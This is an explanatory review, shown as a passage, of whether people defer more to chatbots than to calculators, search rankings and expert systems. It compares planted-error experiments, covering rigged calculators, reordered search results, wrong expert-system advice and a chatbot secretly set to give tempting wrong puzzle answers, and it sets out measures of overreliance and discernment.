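# Whether chatbots invite more deference than search engines, satellite navigation, calculators and expert systems

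## What deference means and how it can be compared across tools

Deference to a tool means accepting or acting on its answer without checking it, or in place of one's own judgement. A shopper who accepts a calculator's total defers to it, and so does a driver who follows satellite navigation down an unfamiliar lane. People can now also defer to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are conversational programs built on large language models. These models learn from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. Chatbots answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and some of the answers are wrong.

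Critics often claim that unreliable AI does harm because people believe it, and that people believe chatbots more readily than they believed earlier tools. The worry about belief predates chatbots. Smith (2019), an economist writing on Oxford University Press's blog, wrote that the danger is that "we think computers are smarter than us". An essay in Mind Matters (2023) applied the worry to language models, whose articulate prose might dazzle people into letting them make important decisions.

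The comparison with earlier tools came from Chirag Shah and Emily Bender of the University of Washington, in response to Google researchers' proposals to make web search conversational. Shah told MIT Technology Review (2022) that people already trust search results uncritically and that natural language makes this "more pronounced". Bender explained that typing a query and getting a list feels like operating a computer, while a conversation suggests that the machine understands. Journalists now treat the comparison as common knowledge. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, acknowledged that fraudsters can manipulate search engines too, but wrote that chatbots present their responses as definitive and that people tend to trust them uncritically. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June 2025 that people trust its chatbot,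 ChatGPT, a great deal although it "should be the tech that you don't trust that much" (NDTV).

Much of the evidence offered for the claim bears on only half of it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *7 ways we're trusting AI too much*, cites a 2025 BBC study in which more than half of leading chatbots' answers about the news contained significant errors. That figure measures how often the chatbots of the time erred, but not how often readers believed them or whether the same readers would have been warier of a search page. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, think the danger of overreliance is serious and in some ways new, but concede that evidence is scarce and that the known cases of harm are often isolated. They attribute this partly to a lack of valid ways to measure overreliance.

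### The tools

A calculator does the arithmetic a user keys in and displays one number. Ranked search, as *Situating Search* (Shah and Bender, 2022) describes it, takes keywords or a question and returns an ordered list of documents, from which the user chooses. Satellite navigation locates the user on a stored map, computes a route and gives turn-by-turn instructions. An expert system gives advice in one field, such as diagnosing a group of diseases, by applying if-then rules that its builders took from human experts. A chatbot composes an answer from patterns it learned in training, sometimes after a web search, and the user can reply.

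| Tool | Answers shown | Voice | Range of topics | Visible sources | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | One | None, only digits | Arithmetic | None, but the user can redo the sum | The user mistypes; the device itself almost never errs |
| Ranked search | Many, in order | Titles and excerpts from the pages' own authors | Almost any | A link for every result | A poor or false page near the top |
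| Satellite navigation | One route, sometimes with alternatives | Short spoken or written commands | Places and routes | The map, and the road ahead | An outdated map, an unsuitable road or the wrong destination |
| Expert system | One recommendation or a short list | Set questions and formal advice | One field | In some systems, the rules applied | A case that the rules do not fit |
| Chatbot | Usually one composed answer | First person, conversational | Almost any | Sometimes links | A fluent false statement or an invented source |

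Some of these cells are simplified. When a chatbot draws on its training alone, it has no sources to show in the ordinary sense, as The Bullshit Machines, an online course about language models, explains. Links have become more common as chatbots have gained web search, but saved conversations contain few. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 chatbot answers from 2023 to 2025 to which users had replied. Of these, 31.9% referred to research, reports, experts or another outside authority, and 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Some links that users saw may be missing from the exported records.

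Search engines don't always give a list either. Google was placing single answers above its links before ChatGPT existed, and in 2021 it answered a query about the "ugliest language in India" by naming Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak. Generative search, which puts an answer written by a language model above or in place of the links, makes search engines even harder to distinguish from chatbots.

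### Trust, reliance and deference

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people how accurate or believable they find a tool or an answer. Reliance is the behaviour of following the tool in a final answer or action. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people also rely on a system to save time or lighten their workload, so a clerk who thinks poorly of a program may still paste in its output. Someone who praises a program in a survey may also check every line it produces. High trust in chatbots, of the kind Altman described, is therefore weak evidence that people follow them when the chatbots are wrong.

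Experimenters have several ways to measure reliance, most of which they took from research on how people use human advice. They can count how often a person's final answer agrees with the tool's. This is simple, but it also counts people who would have given that answer anyway. A stricter method asks for an answer before the advice appears and then counts how often people switch. For numerical estimates there is the "weight of advice", the distance a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance available:

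Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 100, sees a tool's figure of 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

None of these measures quite captures deference, because the result is the same whether a person switches to the tool's answer after checking it carefully or without thinking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to most current research on chatbots, arguing that measures of outcomes alone cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". To tell them apart, a researcher also has to watch what people do before they accept an answer, such as whether they open a source or ask a follow-up question.

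Deference can be reasonable. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the case for preemptionism, the view that when a system is reliably better than you at some kind of question, its verdict should replace your own reasons instead of joining them. The argument is that if the system has a record of being right more often than you are, adding your own judgement will tend to make the result less accurate. Lange rejects this view for AI because users cannot see how a system reached its output and may assume that it has already taken account of what they know. The system also shows none of the hesitation that would reveal that a human expert was struggling. Lange would have people treat the output as one reason among others. They would still defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but they would hold back if the question lay outside the field in which others had validated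 it, if it had shown bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagreed, or if they knew something it had probably not considered.

On either view, how much people use a tool is weak evidence of whether they defer to it too much. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) reports that the software engineers in its sample generally judged generated code with appropriate care, even as they increasingly turned to language models for information.

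### Overreliance and discernment

Overreliance means following a tool when it is wrong. Discernment is the ability to accept its right answers while rejecting its wrong ones. Both are simple to calculate once someone knows which answers were right:

Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

Discernment = (right answers accepted ÷ right answers shown) − (wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown)

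Suppose one tool is right 99% of the time and another 80%, and people accept every answer from both. Deference is then equal, with overreliance at 100% and discernment at zero for each tool. But in 1,000 answers from each, people accept 10 errors from the better tool and 200 from the worse one, so the worse tool causes twenty times the harm.

Now let the users become choosier, so that they reject half of the wrong answers and, by mistake, a tenth of the right ones.

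| Tool and user | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overreliance | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% right, user accepts everything | 990 of 990 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 points |
| 80% right, user accepts everything | 800 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 100% | 0 points |
| 99% right, choosy user | 891 of 990 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 40 points |
| 80% right, choosy user | 720 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 50% | 40 points |

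The choosy user of the worse tool still accepts ten times as many errors as someone who accepts every answer from the better tool. Choosy users accept right answers at the same rate from both tools, and the same is true of wrong answers. Yet they accept 896 of the better tool's 1,000 answers and 820 of the worse tool's, a gap of nearly eight points that comes entirely from the tools' error rates. A researcher who looked only at overall acceptance would wrongly conclude that they defer more to the better tool.

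The number of errors people accept is the number of answers times the tool's error rate times the rate of overreliance. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) calculates "overreliance risk" in a similar way, multiplying how often a model is overconfident by how often people rely on confidently worded answers. People relied on such answers about 65% of the time. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, the risk averaged nearly 10% across languages.

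Error rate and overreliance may not be independent. Emily Bender (2024), in *Information literacy and chatbots as search*, calls a system that is right 95% of the time arguably more dangerous than one that is right 50% of the time, because people will trust it more and be less able to catch the remaining 5%. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) likewise suggests that good enough accuracy could put an end to fact-checking. In 1,000 answers, the better system gives 50 wrong ones and the worse system 500. Even if people accepted all 50, they would have to catch more than 450 of the 500 for the worse system to do less damage on a plain count of errors. That is a high bar, but people could meet it if they soon learned to check everything the worse system told them, or gave up on it.

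Choosiness has costs of its own, which Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked out for expert systems and similar aids. (They wrote the paper around 1989, when expert systems were in fashion.) They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time alone and has an aid that is right 70% of the time. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but is no likelier to accept good advice than bad. After a rejection there is less time left to solve the problem, so the person's own accuracy falls to 40%. The result is

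0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.55

which is worse than the person alone and worse than the aid alone. If the same person accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong, a discernment of 40 points, accuracy rises to about 66%. That beats working alone but still falls short of the 70% that blind acceptance would have brought. With a discernment of 80 points, even an aid that is right only 55% of the time lifts the pair to 68%. Lehner and colleagues do not offer this as a full model of how people use advice. It does show why a low rate of deference is no virtue unless the user can tell good answers from bad.

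### What a fair comparison needs

To find out whether people defer more to a chatbot than to an older tool, an experimenter should give both the same task. Someone who accepts a chatbot's suggestion for dinner but questions a satellite navigation system's route over a mountain may be responding to the difference between the tasks rather than the tools. This requirement limits which comparisons are possible. Chatbots share little besides arithmetic with calculators. They overlap most with search engines, which makes that pair the easiest to compare.

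The tools should also be wrong equally often, because people check a tool more carefully when it has just misled them. Experimenters can control the error rate with planted errors, which are wrong answers they put into a tool's output to see whether users notice.

A fair comparison needs errors that are equally easy to notice, as well as equal error rates. People are more likely to suspect a calculator's answer of 560 for 7 × 8 than a wrong date in the middle of a well-written paragraph. If they catch the first and miss the second, the difference may come from the errors rather than the tools. The experimenter therefore needs to use the same mistake in both tools, or mistakes that people spot equally often when the mistakes aren't presented as a tool's output.

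Tools also differ in how much effort it takes to check an answer. Biswas and Lin draw on earlier research suggesting that people check when the value and the stakes justify the effort. On a search page, rival documents are one click away. A chatbot user without links must open another tool or ask the chatbot whether it is sure, which means relying on the same system that made the claim. Bender told the University of Washington (2022) about a friend who waited on hold for a nurse who could not help because the friend was not on a compatible medical plan. Bender said a page of links would quickly have shown that there were different plans.

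Real tools almost never meet these conditions, because they differ in many features at once. Someone who switches from ranked search to a chatbot gets a single answer instead of a list, written in the first person and perhaps without links. The rate and kind of errors change too. If people then accept more wrong answers, one or several of these changes could be responsible. Experience with the tool also matters, because people have had decades to learn what calculators get wrong but only a few years to learn the same about chatbots, whose accuracy has shifted with almost every release.

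Deference is harder to measure with chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the older measures depend on identifying a single moment when a person accepts or rejects one piece of advice. In a long exchange there may be no such moment, since the chatbot can shape how the user frames the question before it recommends anything. A user may also keep one paragraph of a reply and discard the next. Neither overreliance nor discernment can be measured for advice about a career or a marriage, because there is no known correct answer to compare it with.

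Missing links and errors that are hard to see are part of what many people mean when they call chatbots dangerous, so a study that equalises them across tools tests a tool that few people use. Comparing whole products as people find them can show whether deference is higher in practice. To learn why, the experimenter has to hold the answers and their errors constant and change one thing, for instance by wording the same false statement with and without an "I".

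## Experiments that planted errors in calculators, search rankings, expert systems and chatbots

Since the 1980s, researchers have rigged calculators to show wrong answers. They have also shuffled search results so that weaker pages came first, given people bad advice from a legal expert system, and secretly instructed a chatbot to get puzzles wrong. In most of these experiments, a large share of people went along with the mistakes. None of the experiments compared a chatbot with an older tool, so they show how much people already deferred to the older tools but can't settle whether chatbots invite more deference.

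### Calculators

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, ran three studies with university students, who believed they were trying out a tutoring program with an on-screen calculator. The first study had 240 students in Louisiana. The calculator worked normally for half of them. For the other 120, it added 15% to the correct answers on two of the six problems and rounded to a whole number. A student who typed 1,994 − 1,942 saw 60 instead of 52, and one who divided 6,766 by 12 saw 648 instead of 563.83. Typing the problem again gave the same wrong answer.

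The researchers used keystrokes to detect suspicion. They counted students as suspicious of an answer if they typed the whole problem in at least twice, or if they saw the wrong answer and entered the right one. Students with the working calculator almost never retyped these two problems, so retyping is a fair sign of doubt. A comment box at the end also let everyone report that something was wrong with the calculator.

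Few students showed any suspicion of the faulty calculator. Of the 94 who used it for the subtraction, 20 (21%) did, as did 8 of the 109 (7%) who used it for the division. Only 4 of the 120 students reported any suspicion at the end. The subtraction isn't hard to check, since a number ending in 4 minus a number ending in 2 has to end in 2. For some students, the researchers made the calculator wait four seconds before showing its answers, hoping they would start working out the answer themselves, but the delay had no detectable effect.

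An error of 15% may have been too small to notice. LaCour and colleagues tested errors of 30%, 60%, 90% and 120% on 61 people and found that only the largest made much difference. In the second study, with 120 students in Texas, the calculator therefore gave 114 as the answer to the subtraction. This time 53 of 87 users (61%) showed suspicion. For the division, the calculator gave about 1,240, more than twice the right answer, but only 16 of 110 users (15%) showed suspicion.

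The wording of the problem also mattered in the second study. In both studies, half of the students saw a bare sum, while the other half had to say how old their grandmother was in 1994 if she was born in 1942. In the first study, the wrong answer was 60, a plausible age for a grandmother, and the wording made no detectable difference. In the second, it was an implausible 114, and the wording made a large difference. When LaCour and colleagues compared the studies, the bigger error seemed to have raised suspicion mainly among students who had the word problems.

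The second study also included answers that break basic rules of arithmetic. The calculator showed −9 × −7 as −63, and 42 of 72 users (58%) became suspicious. It also showed 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45, although half of 0.9 must be less than 0.9, and only 26 of 99 users (26%) became suspicious.

In all three studies, students who scored higher on 28 numeracy questions, on topics such as fractions and probability, were more likely to show suspicion. But they were no less likely to use the calculator, even for −9 × −7. Students who became suspicious over the subtraction went on using the calculator for later problems about as often as everyone else.

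Offering a prize did not clearly make students more likely to suspect the planted errors. In the third study, LaCour and colleagues told 122 students that 12 of the top-scoring 15% would win a $5 gift card. These students did better on the numeracy questions than those in the earlier studies, which suggests that they were trying harder. But 55% of users (53 of 96) suspected the subtraction, slightly less than without the prize, while 30% (28 of 94) suspected the division, twice the share without it. For the multiplications, suspicion fell from 58% to 39% on the sign error and rose from 26% to 38% on the other error. For the subtraction and division combined, the researchers found no significant difference between students who were offered the prize and those who were not.

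A student who typed the subtraction into the calculator twice, saw 60 both times and then entered 60 counts as suspicious, even though the student accepted its answer. The share of students who accepted a wrong answer may therefore be higher than the share who showed no suspicion.

### Search rankings

A search page leaves the choice of answer to the user, so deferring to it mostly means trusting the order of its results. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google we trust*, tracked college students' eye movements as they chose among Google's results. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the summaries under those links were less relevant to the question. When the researchers reordered the results to make them worse, the students examined the page more closely but were still less successful at the task. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google,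 but less than 10 years ago*, found the same trust, though somewhat weaker.

However, clicking on a link commits a person to very little. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), by some of the same researchers, compared clicks with separate judgements of each result's relevance and concluded that clicks are informative but biased. Someone may click on the top result because it is usually good, read two lines and go back. That person has deferred to Google about where to look first, but not about what is true.

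Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, ran five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India to test whether search ranking changes what people think. The voters said how likely they were to support each candidate, researched the candidates with a search engine, and then answered again. For some voters, the researchers ranked pages favouring one candidate first. Citizens Count's *Can Google change your vote?* lists samples of 102 voters in San Diego, 2,100 across the United States and 2,150 in India, and reports that the favoured candidate gained support each time.

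Epstein and Robertson put the shift at 20% or more, and higher in some demographic groups. The percentage is easy to misread because it measures growth in a candidate's support. If 50 of 100 voters back a candidate before the search and 60 do afterwards, support has grown by 20%, but only 10 voters in 100 have changed their preference. *Watching the watchers*, Zweig's critique of how people have read the study, quotes Epstein elsewhere describing the effect as a shift of up to 80% of voters in some groups. In the Indian experiment, run during a real election, voters who saw the biased rankings were about 12% more likely to favour the promoted candidate, according to Brookings' *Can search results swing an election*. Brookings also warned against projecting such effects onto whole elections, because some undecided voters are more open to influence than others and not all of them use a search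 engine to learn about candidates.

Few participants noticed the bias. In India, 99.3% were unaware of it, according to Brookings. In the nationwide American experiment, the 8.6% who did notice moved further towards the promoted candidate, on average, than those who did not. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?* (2024), a replication from Epstein's group, calls the reason unclear but suggests that people may have "inordinate faith in the validity of computer output". Those who noticed the bias may instead simply have read more of the pages, and so absorbed more praise for one candidate.

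These shifts may not be deference. A voter could read every page critically, believe only what deserved belief, and still favour the candidate whose best coverage came first, because the ranking affected which evidence the voter read. This could happen without the voter trusting the search engine at all. An acceptance rate is also impossible to calculate, because preferring either candidate is not an error.

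News stories can be plainly false, which makes them a better test. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the truth of recently published articles and encouraged some of them to search online before answering. Among 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true, according to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*. Repeated experiments gave consistent results. The researchers had not planted anything in the search engine, but they found the effect concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information.

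Searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, but its effect on belief in true stories from mainstream outlets was inconsistent. People therefore became more willing to believe unreliable outlets, whether their stories were true or false, and did not get much better at telling the two apart.

These results suggest that links don't always protect people. Pages that contradict a false story may be one click away, but a person who searches for the story's odd phrasing can find other pages that repeat it. Nieman Lab, in an article on the research, suggested that ideas become especially persuasive when people feel that they worked to discover them. If so, a search engine can strengthen a false belief even when nobody regards it as an authority. A chatbot's finished answer gives less of that feeling, though a user who reached it through several questions may have some of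 it.

### Expert systems and the belief that machines are objective

Expert systems are more like chatbots than calculators are, because they give advice and reasons in words. Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, gave 71 people cases to judge with wrong advice from an expert system. Thirty-six people agreed with the system every time, and the other 35 disagreed at least once.

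Later papers often give a different figure. *Whom Do We Trust?* (Amiot, Charoy and Dinet, 2023) reports that people agreed with the wrong advice 79% of the time, even though they also had an attorney's correct analysis. Dijkstra's abstract gives only the split between the 36 people who always agreed and the 35 who disagreed at least once. It would be a mistake to read the 79% as a share of people, but the figures are compatible if it counts separate judgements. In that case, the 35 must still have accepted the wrong advice in about 57% of their cases.

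Dijkstra tried to explain the agreement with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a theory of persuasion which holds that people sometimes weigh an argument and sometimes rely on a cue, such as the apparent expertise of the person making it. The people who always agreed with the system reported less mental effort, remembered less afterwards and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system. Their poor recall makes this fairly convincing. However, Dijkstra grouped people by how they had responded to the system, so the cause could run the other way for some of them. They may have found a case easy, happened to reach the same wrong conclusion as the system, and therefore had little reason to study its advice.

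People may stop thinking when a computer gives them advice because they believe machines are more objective than people. Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, showed 84 people advice that supposedly came from an expert system or a human adviser. People considered the expert system more objective and more rational, even though the argument was the same. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice came from an expert system and took the form of if-then rules. The experiment did not measure whether people followed the advice.

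The belief was old by then. *Credibility and Computing Technology*, an article for computer scientists, points to decades of films and novels in which computers are infallible sidekicks. It adds that errors undermine trust in a system, often permanently. Psychologists have since found evidence of both tendencies. In experiments that Amiot and colleagues review, people gave more weight to a recommendation labelled as an algorithm's than to one from other people. But *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites research in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake often used it less afterwards. LaCour's students, by contrast, kept using a calculator they had reason to doubt.

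Amiot and colleagues tested whether people behave differently in a conversation when they believe they are talking to a chatbot rather than a human. They put 20 multiple-choice questions about surviving in the wilderness to 48 French speakers over a messaging service. Half of the participants thought they were talking to a chatbot called COCCO and half to a researcher called Hugo, but a member of the team secretly sent all the messages. The supposedChatbot or researcher sometimes offered a hint, or contradicted an answer and let the participant change it. Participants complied with the supposed chatbot 64% of the time and with the supposed human 31% of the time. The Hugo group also sent 75 messages justifying their answers, compared with 4 from the COCCO group.

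The label may not explain the whole effect. COCCO replied in about 2 seconds and Hugo in about 12, and the researchers left small typing errors in Hugo's messages to make him convincing. Some participants may have taken COCCO's speed and lack of typing errors as signs of competence. The assistant contradicted both right and wrong answers, so the 64% measures reliance, not overreliance. Unlike a modern chatbot, COCCO drew its replies from a small stock of phrases, so people seem to have deferred to it even though it sounded like a machine.

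### Chatbots

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, planted errors in a real chatbot. They took their questions from an expanded version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

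In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven such questions in a laboratory. Of these people, 238 had a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which they could consult if they wished, and the other 121 had no chatbot. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each question, made the chatbot either give the right answer or confidently give the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation in both cases.

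People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their discernment, the difference between those two rates, was about 13 points. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Across all questions, including those on which they never opened the chat, people with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

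The 79.8% needs care, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones that many people would have given anyway. The group without a chatbot missed more than half of the questions. The effect of consulting the chatbot is easier to see with a rough calculation. Suppose that people who left the chat closed did as well as the group that had none. Then, to produce the overall accuracy of 31.5%, people who opened the chat and met a wrong answer must have been right about 19% of the time:

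0.528 × 0.187 + 0.472 × 0.458 ≈ 0.315

Accuracy of 19% is consistent with people rejecting 20.2% of the chatbot's wrong answers, since some who rejected one would have made another mistake. Consulting the chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 27 points, from 46% to 19%. So of every 80 wrong answers that people accepted from the chatbot, about 27 replaced a right answer they would have given without it. In the other 53 or so cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

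The same questions were hard enough that deferring to the chatbot slightly improved accuracy overall. The chatbot was wrong about half of the time, but averaging people's accuracy when it was right and when it was wrong gives about 51%, compared with 46% for people working alone. By the same arithmetic, people would have done as well with a chatbot that was right on only 36% of these questions as they did alone. On problems that most people can solve, deferring to a tool that inaccurate would make them much less accurate.

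People with the chatbot rated their confidence in their answers at 77 on a scale of 0 to 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more of the wrong answers. In a later experiment, which asked about confidence after every question, people gave an average of 82 when the chatbot was available and 78 on a question without it. Whether the chatbot was right or wrong made no significant difference to their confidence.

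In the second experiment, 228 of 485 people had 30 seconds for each question. They followed 67.4% of the chatbot's right answers and 72.3% of its wrong ones, compared with 80.3% and 74.6% for those without a time limit. The difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that time pressure stopped people from telling right answers from wrong ones.

Money and feedback did help people tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. In the third experiment, 238 of 450 people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had got it right. They followed 57.7% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others followed 80.0%. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. Discernment, the gap between the rates for right and wrong answers, was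 34.5 points with money and feedback and less than 8 without.

This result differs from that of the calculator studies, in which the chance of winning a gift card did not make students more suspicious. Shaw and Nave offered payment and feedback together, whereas LaCour and colleagues offered only a small chance of a prize. The feedback may well account for most of the effect Shaw and Nave found, because people who saw "incorrect" after following the chatbot had a reason to check its next answer. The chance of a gift card gave students no sign that the calculator was broken. An experiment that offered payment and feedback separately could test this explanation.

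In the first experiment, people whose stated trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who did better on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to follow one. Trust often predicts reliance poorly, so the strong link here is notable, but the researchers asked about trust after the puzzles, and some people may have been describing what they had just done.

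Shaw and Nave pooled 1,372 participants from all their experiments, including a small online sample. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, overrode it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and overrode it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

Shaw and Nave call the 73.2% "cognitive surrender", which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with "cognitive offloading", such as using a calculator, in which people give a tool part of the work but keep control of the reasoning. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the theory behind the experiments as describing a third mode of human thought, alongside intuition and deliberation.

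The experiments don't establish that much. They counted anyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, even someone who read the chatbot's explanation, tried to follow the algebra and found it convincing. No group received the same wrong answers from another source, such as a search result, a textbook or a fellow student. A calculator is also an awkward contrast, because students who accept 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9 are not keeping much control of the reasoning.

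### Acceptance rates side by side

The table gives the share of planted errors that people accepted. The calculator figures are approximate because they count an error as accepted if a student who used the calculator showed no sign of suspicion. The chatbot figures cover only questions on which people opened the chat. The table omits search rankings because the experiments on them measured clicks, changes in support for candidates and belief in outside news stories, not how often people accepted a search engine's wrong answers.

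| Tool and source | Planted error | People | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator (LaCour and colleagues) | Subtraction 15% too high | 94 | 79% | – |
| | Division 15% too high | 109 | 93% | – |
| | Subtraction 120% too high | 87 | 39% | – |
| | Division 120% too high | 110 | 85% | – |
| | Wrong sign | 72 | 42% | – |
| | 0.5 × 0.9 = 3.45 | 99 | 74% | – |
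| Calculator, with a prize on offer | Subtraction 120% too high | 96 | 45% | – |
| | Division 120% too high | 94 | 70% | – |
| | Wrong sign | 75 | 61% | – |
| | 0.5 × 0.9 = 3.45 | 94 | 62% | – |
| Expert system (Dijkstra, as Amiot and colleagues report it) | Wrong advice on law cases | 71 | 79% | – |
| Chatbot (Shaw and Nave), first experiment | Tempting wrong answer | 238 | 80% | 93% |
| Chatbot, second experiment, no time limit | Tempting wrong answer | 257 | 75% | 80% |
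| Chatbot, second experiment, 30 seconds | Tempting wrong answer | 228 | 72% | 67% |
| Chatbot, third experiment, no payment or feedback | Tempting wrong answer | 212 | 80% | 88% |
| Chatbot, third experiment, payment and feedback | Tempting wrong answer | 238 | 58% | 92% |

Each of the three tools has a figure close to 80%, which doesn't show that they are about equally persuasive, because acceptance depends on the error planted. For the calculator alone, the rate ranges from 39% to 93%, depending on the sum and the size of the error. By picking a different sum, a researcher could have made the calculator look much more or much less persuasive than the chatbot. Shaw and Nave could likewise have changed the chatbot's rate by picking different puzzles. They had it give wrong answers that tempt people even without a chatbot, and these are about as hard to spot as errors in arithmetic can be.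 If the chatbot had said that the ball cost $40, the acceptance rate would surely have been lower.

Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI system without deferring to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) compared doctors who saw an AI system's suggested diagnoses with doctors for whom the system ran unseen in the background. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors made the same mistake in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they could not. On these figures, the suggestion accounts for about 17 of the 57 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant. Amiot and colleagues' account of Dijkstra's study gives no such baseline for the 79% figure, so it is unclear how many people would have misjudged the law cases on their own.

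The rates also depend on which responses the researchers counted. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to consult the chatbot, and nearly half the time they did not. The 80% rate covers only the questions on which they consulted it, and would fall to about 42% if it covered every question on which the chatbot was set to be wrong. People who consult a chatbot about a puzzle are presumably more likely to be stuck on it, or to want an answer without effort. The calculator rates likewise leave out students who did a sum in their heads.

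Skill also helps people catch errors, but even experts miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Accountants might have caught more of the calculator's errors than LaCour's undergraduates did, and mathematicians more of the chatbot's.

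Finally, tools have different reputations before an experiment begins, and they can also earn one during it. Dratsch and colleagues made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the radiologists would find the system credible, then introduced errors. Calculators had decades of almost perfect arithmetic behind them before researchers planted errors in them. Simple probability can show how much a reputation should count. If you get one sum in 20 wrong and a calculator gets one in 10,000 wrong, the odds are roughly 500 to 1 that the mistake is yours when you disagree. If you are just as accurate on some other kind of question but consult a chatbot that gets one in 10 of them wrong, a disagreement is about twice as likely to be the chatbot's mistake as yours.

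A student who accepts 60 as the difference between 1,994 and 1,942 therefore has a decent excuse, even though checking the last digit would have caught the error. The people who received feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment had less excuse, because they could see after every question whether they had been right. They still followed more than half of the wrong answers.

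## Experiments that gave people a chatbot or a search engine for the same task

Several research teams have given some people a language model and others a search engine for the same task. People with the model often did much worse than search engine users on questions that the model got wrong. But the search engine users rarely met the same wrong answers, so the experiments don't show how many of them would have accepted one, or whether people defer more to the model.

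### Choosing a car

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 Americans to buy vehicles for an imaginary delivery service. Each person made five choices, each between two SUVs. The better SUV was always the one with more cargo space for its length, because it could carry many parcels and still park easily, so each choice had a right answer that people could work out from four measurements.

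Some participants used a search engine that returned links from Bing. The others used a tool running GPT-3.5, the most advanced model OpenAI offered to outside developers at the time of the experiment, in spring 2023. The tool answered in prose and gave no sources. It also refused any query that referred back to an earlier one, because the researchers wanted the tools to differ in the kind of answer they gave, not in whether they could hold a conversation. The experiment therefore compares prose answers with lists of links, and leaves out the back-and-forth that is much of what makes a tool feel like a chatbot.

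People using the model took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for people using the search engine. On the first four choices, which the model usually got right, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 95% with the model and 92% with the search engine.

The fifth choice was the same for everyone and involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers had defined cargo space as the space with the rear seats folded down, but GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's figure with the seats up. This made the car with more room look like the one with less. Of the people using GPT-3.5, 47% chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using the search engine.

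Spatharioti and colleagues counted what the model told each of its 51 users on this last choice:

| Queries made | People | Model gave the right answer | Model gave the wrong answer | People who chose as the model advised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Two | 10 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Four or more | 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 51 | 24 | 27 | 51 |

All 51 people followed the answer the model gave them, which was wrong for 27 and right for 24. Overreliance was therefore 100% and discernment was zero. The 47% accuracy is the share of people who received a right answer. Chance can't explain this result, because if the 27 had ignored the model and guessed, about half would have picked the other car.

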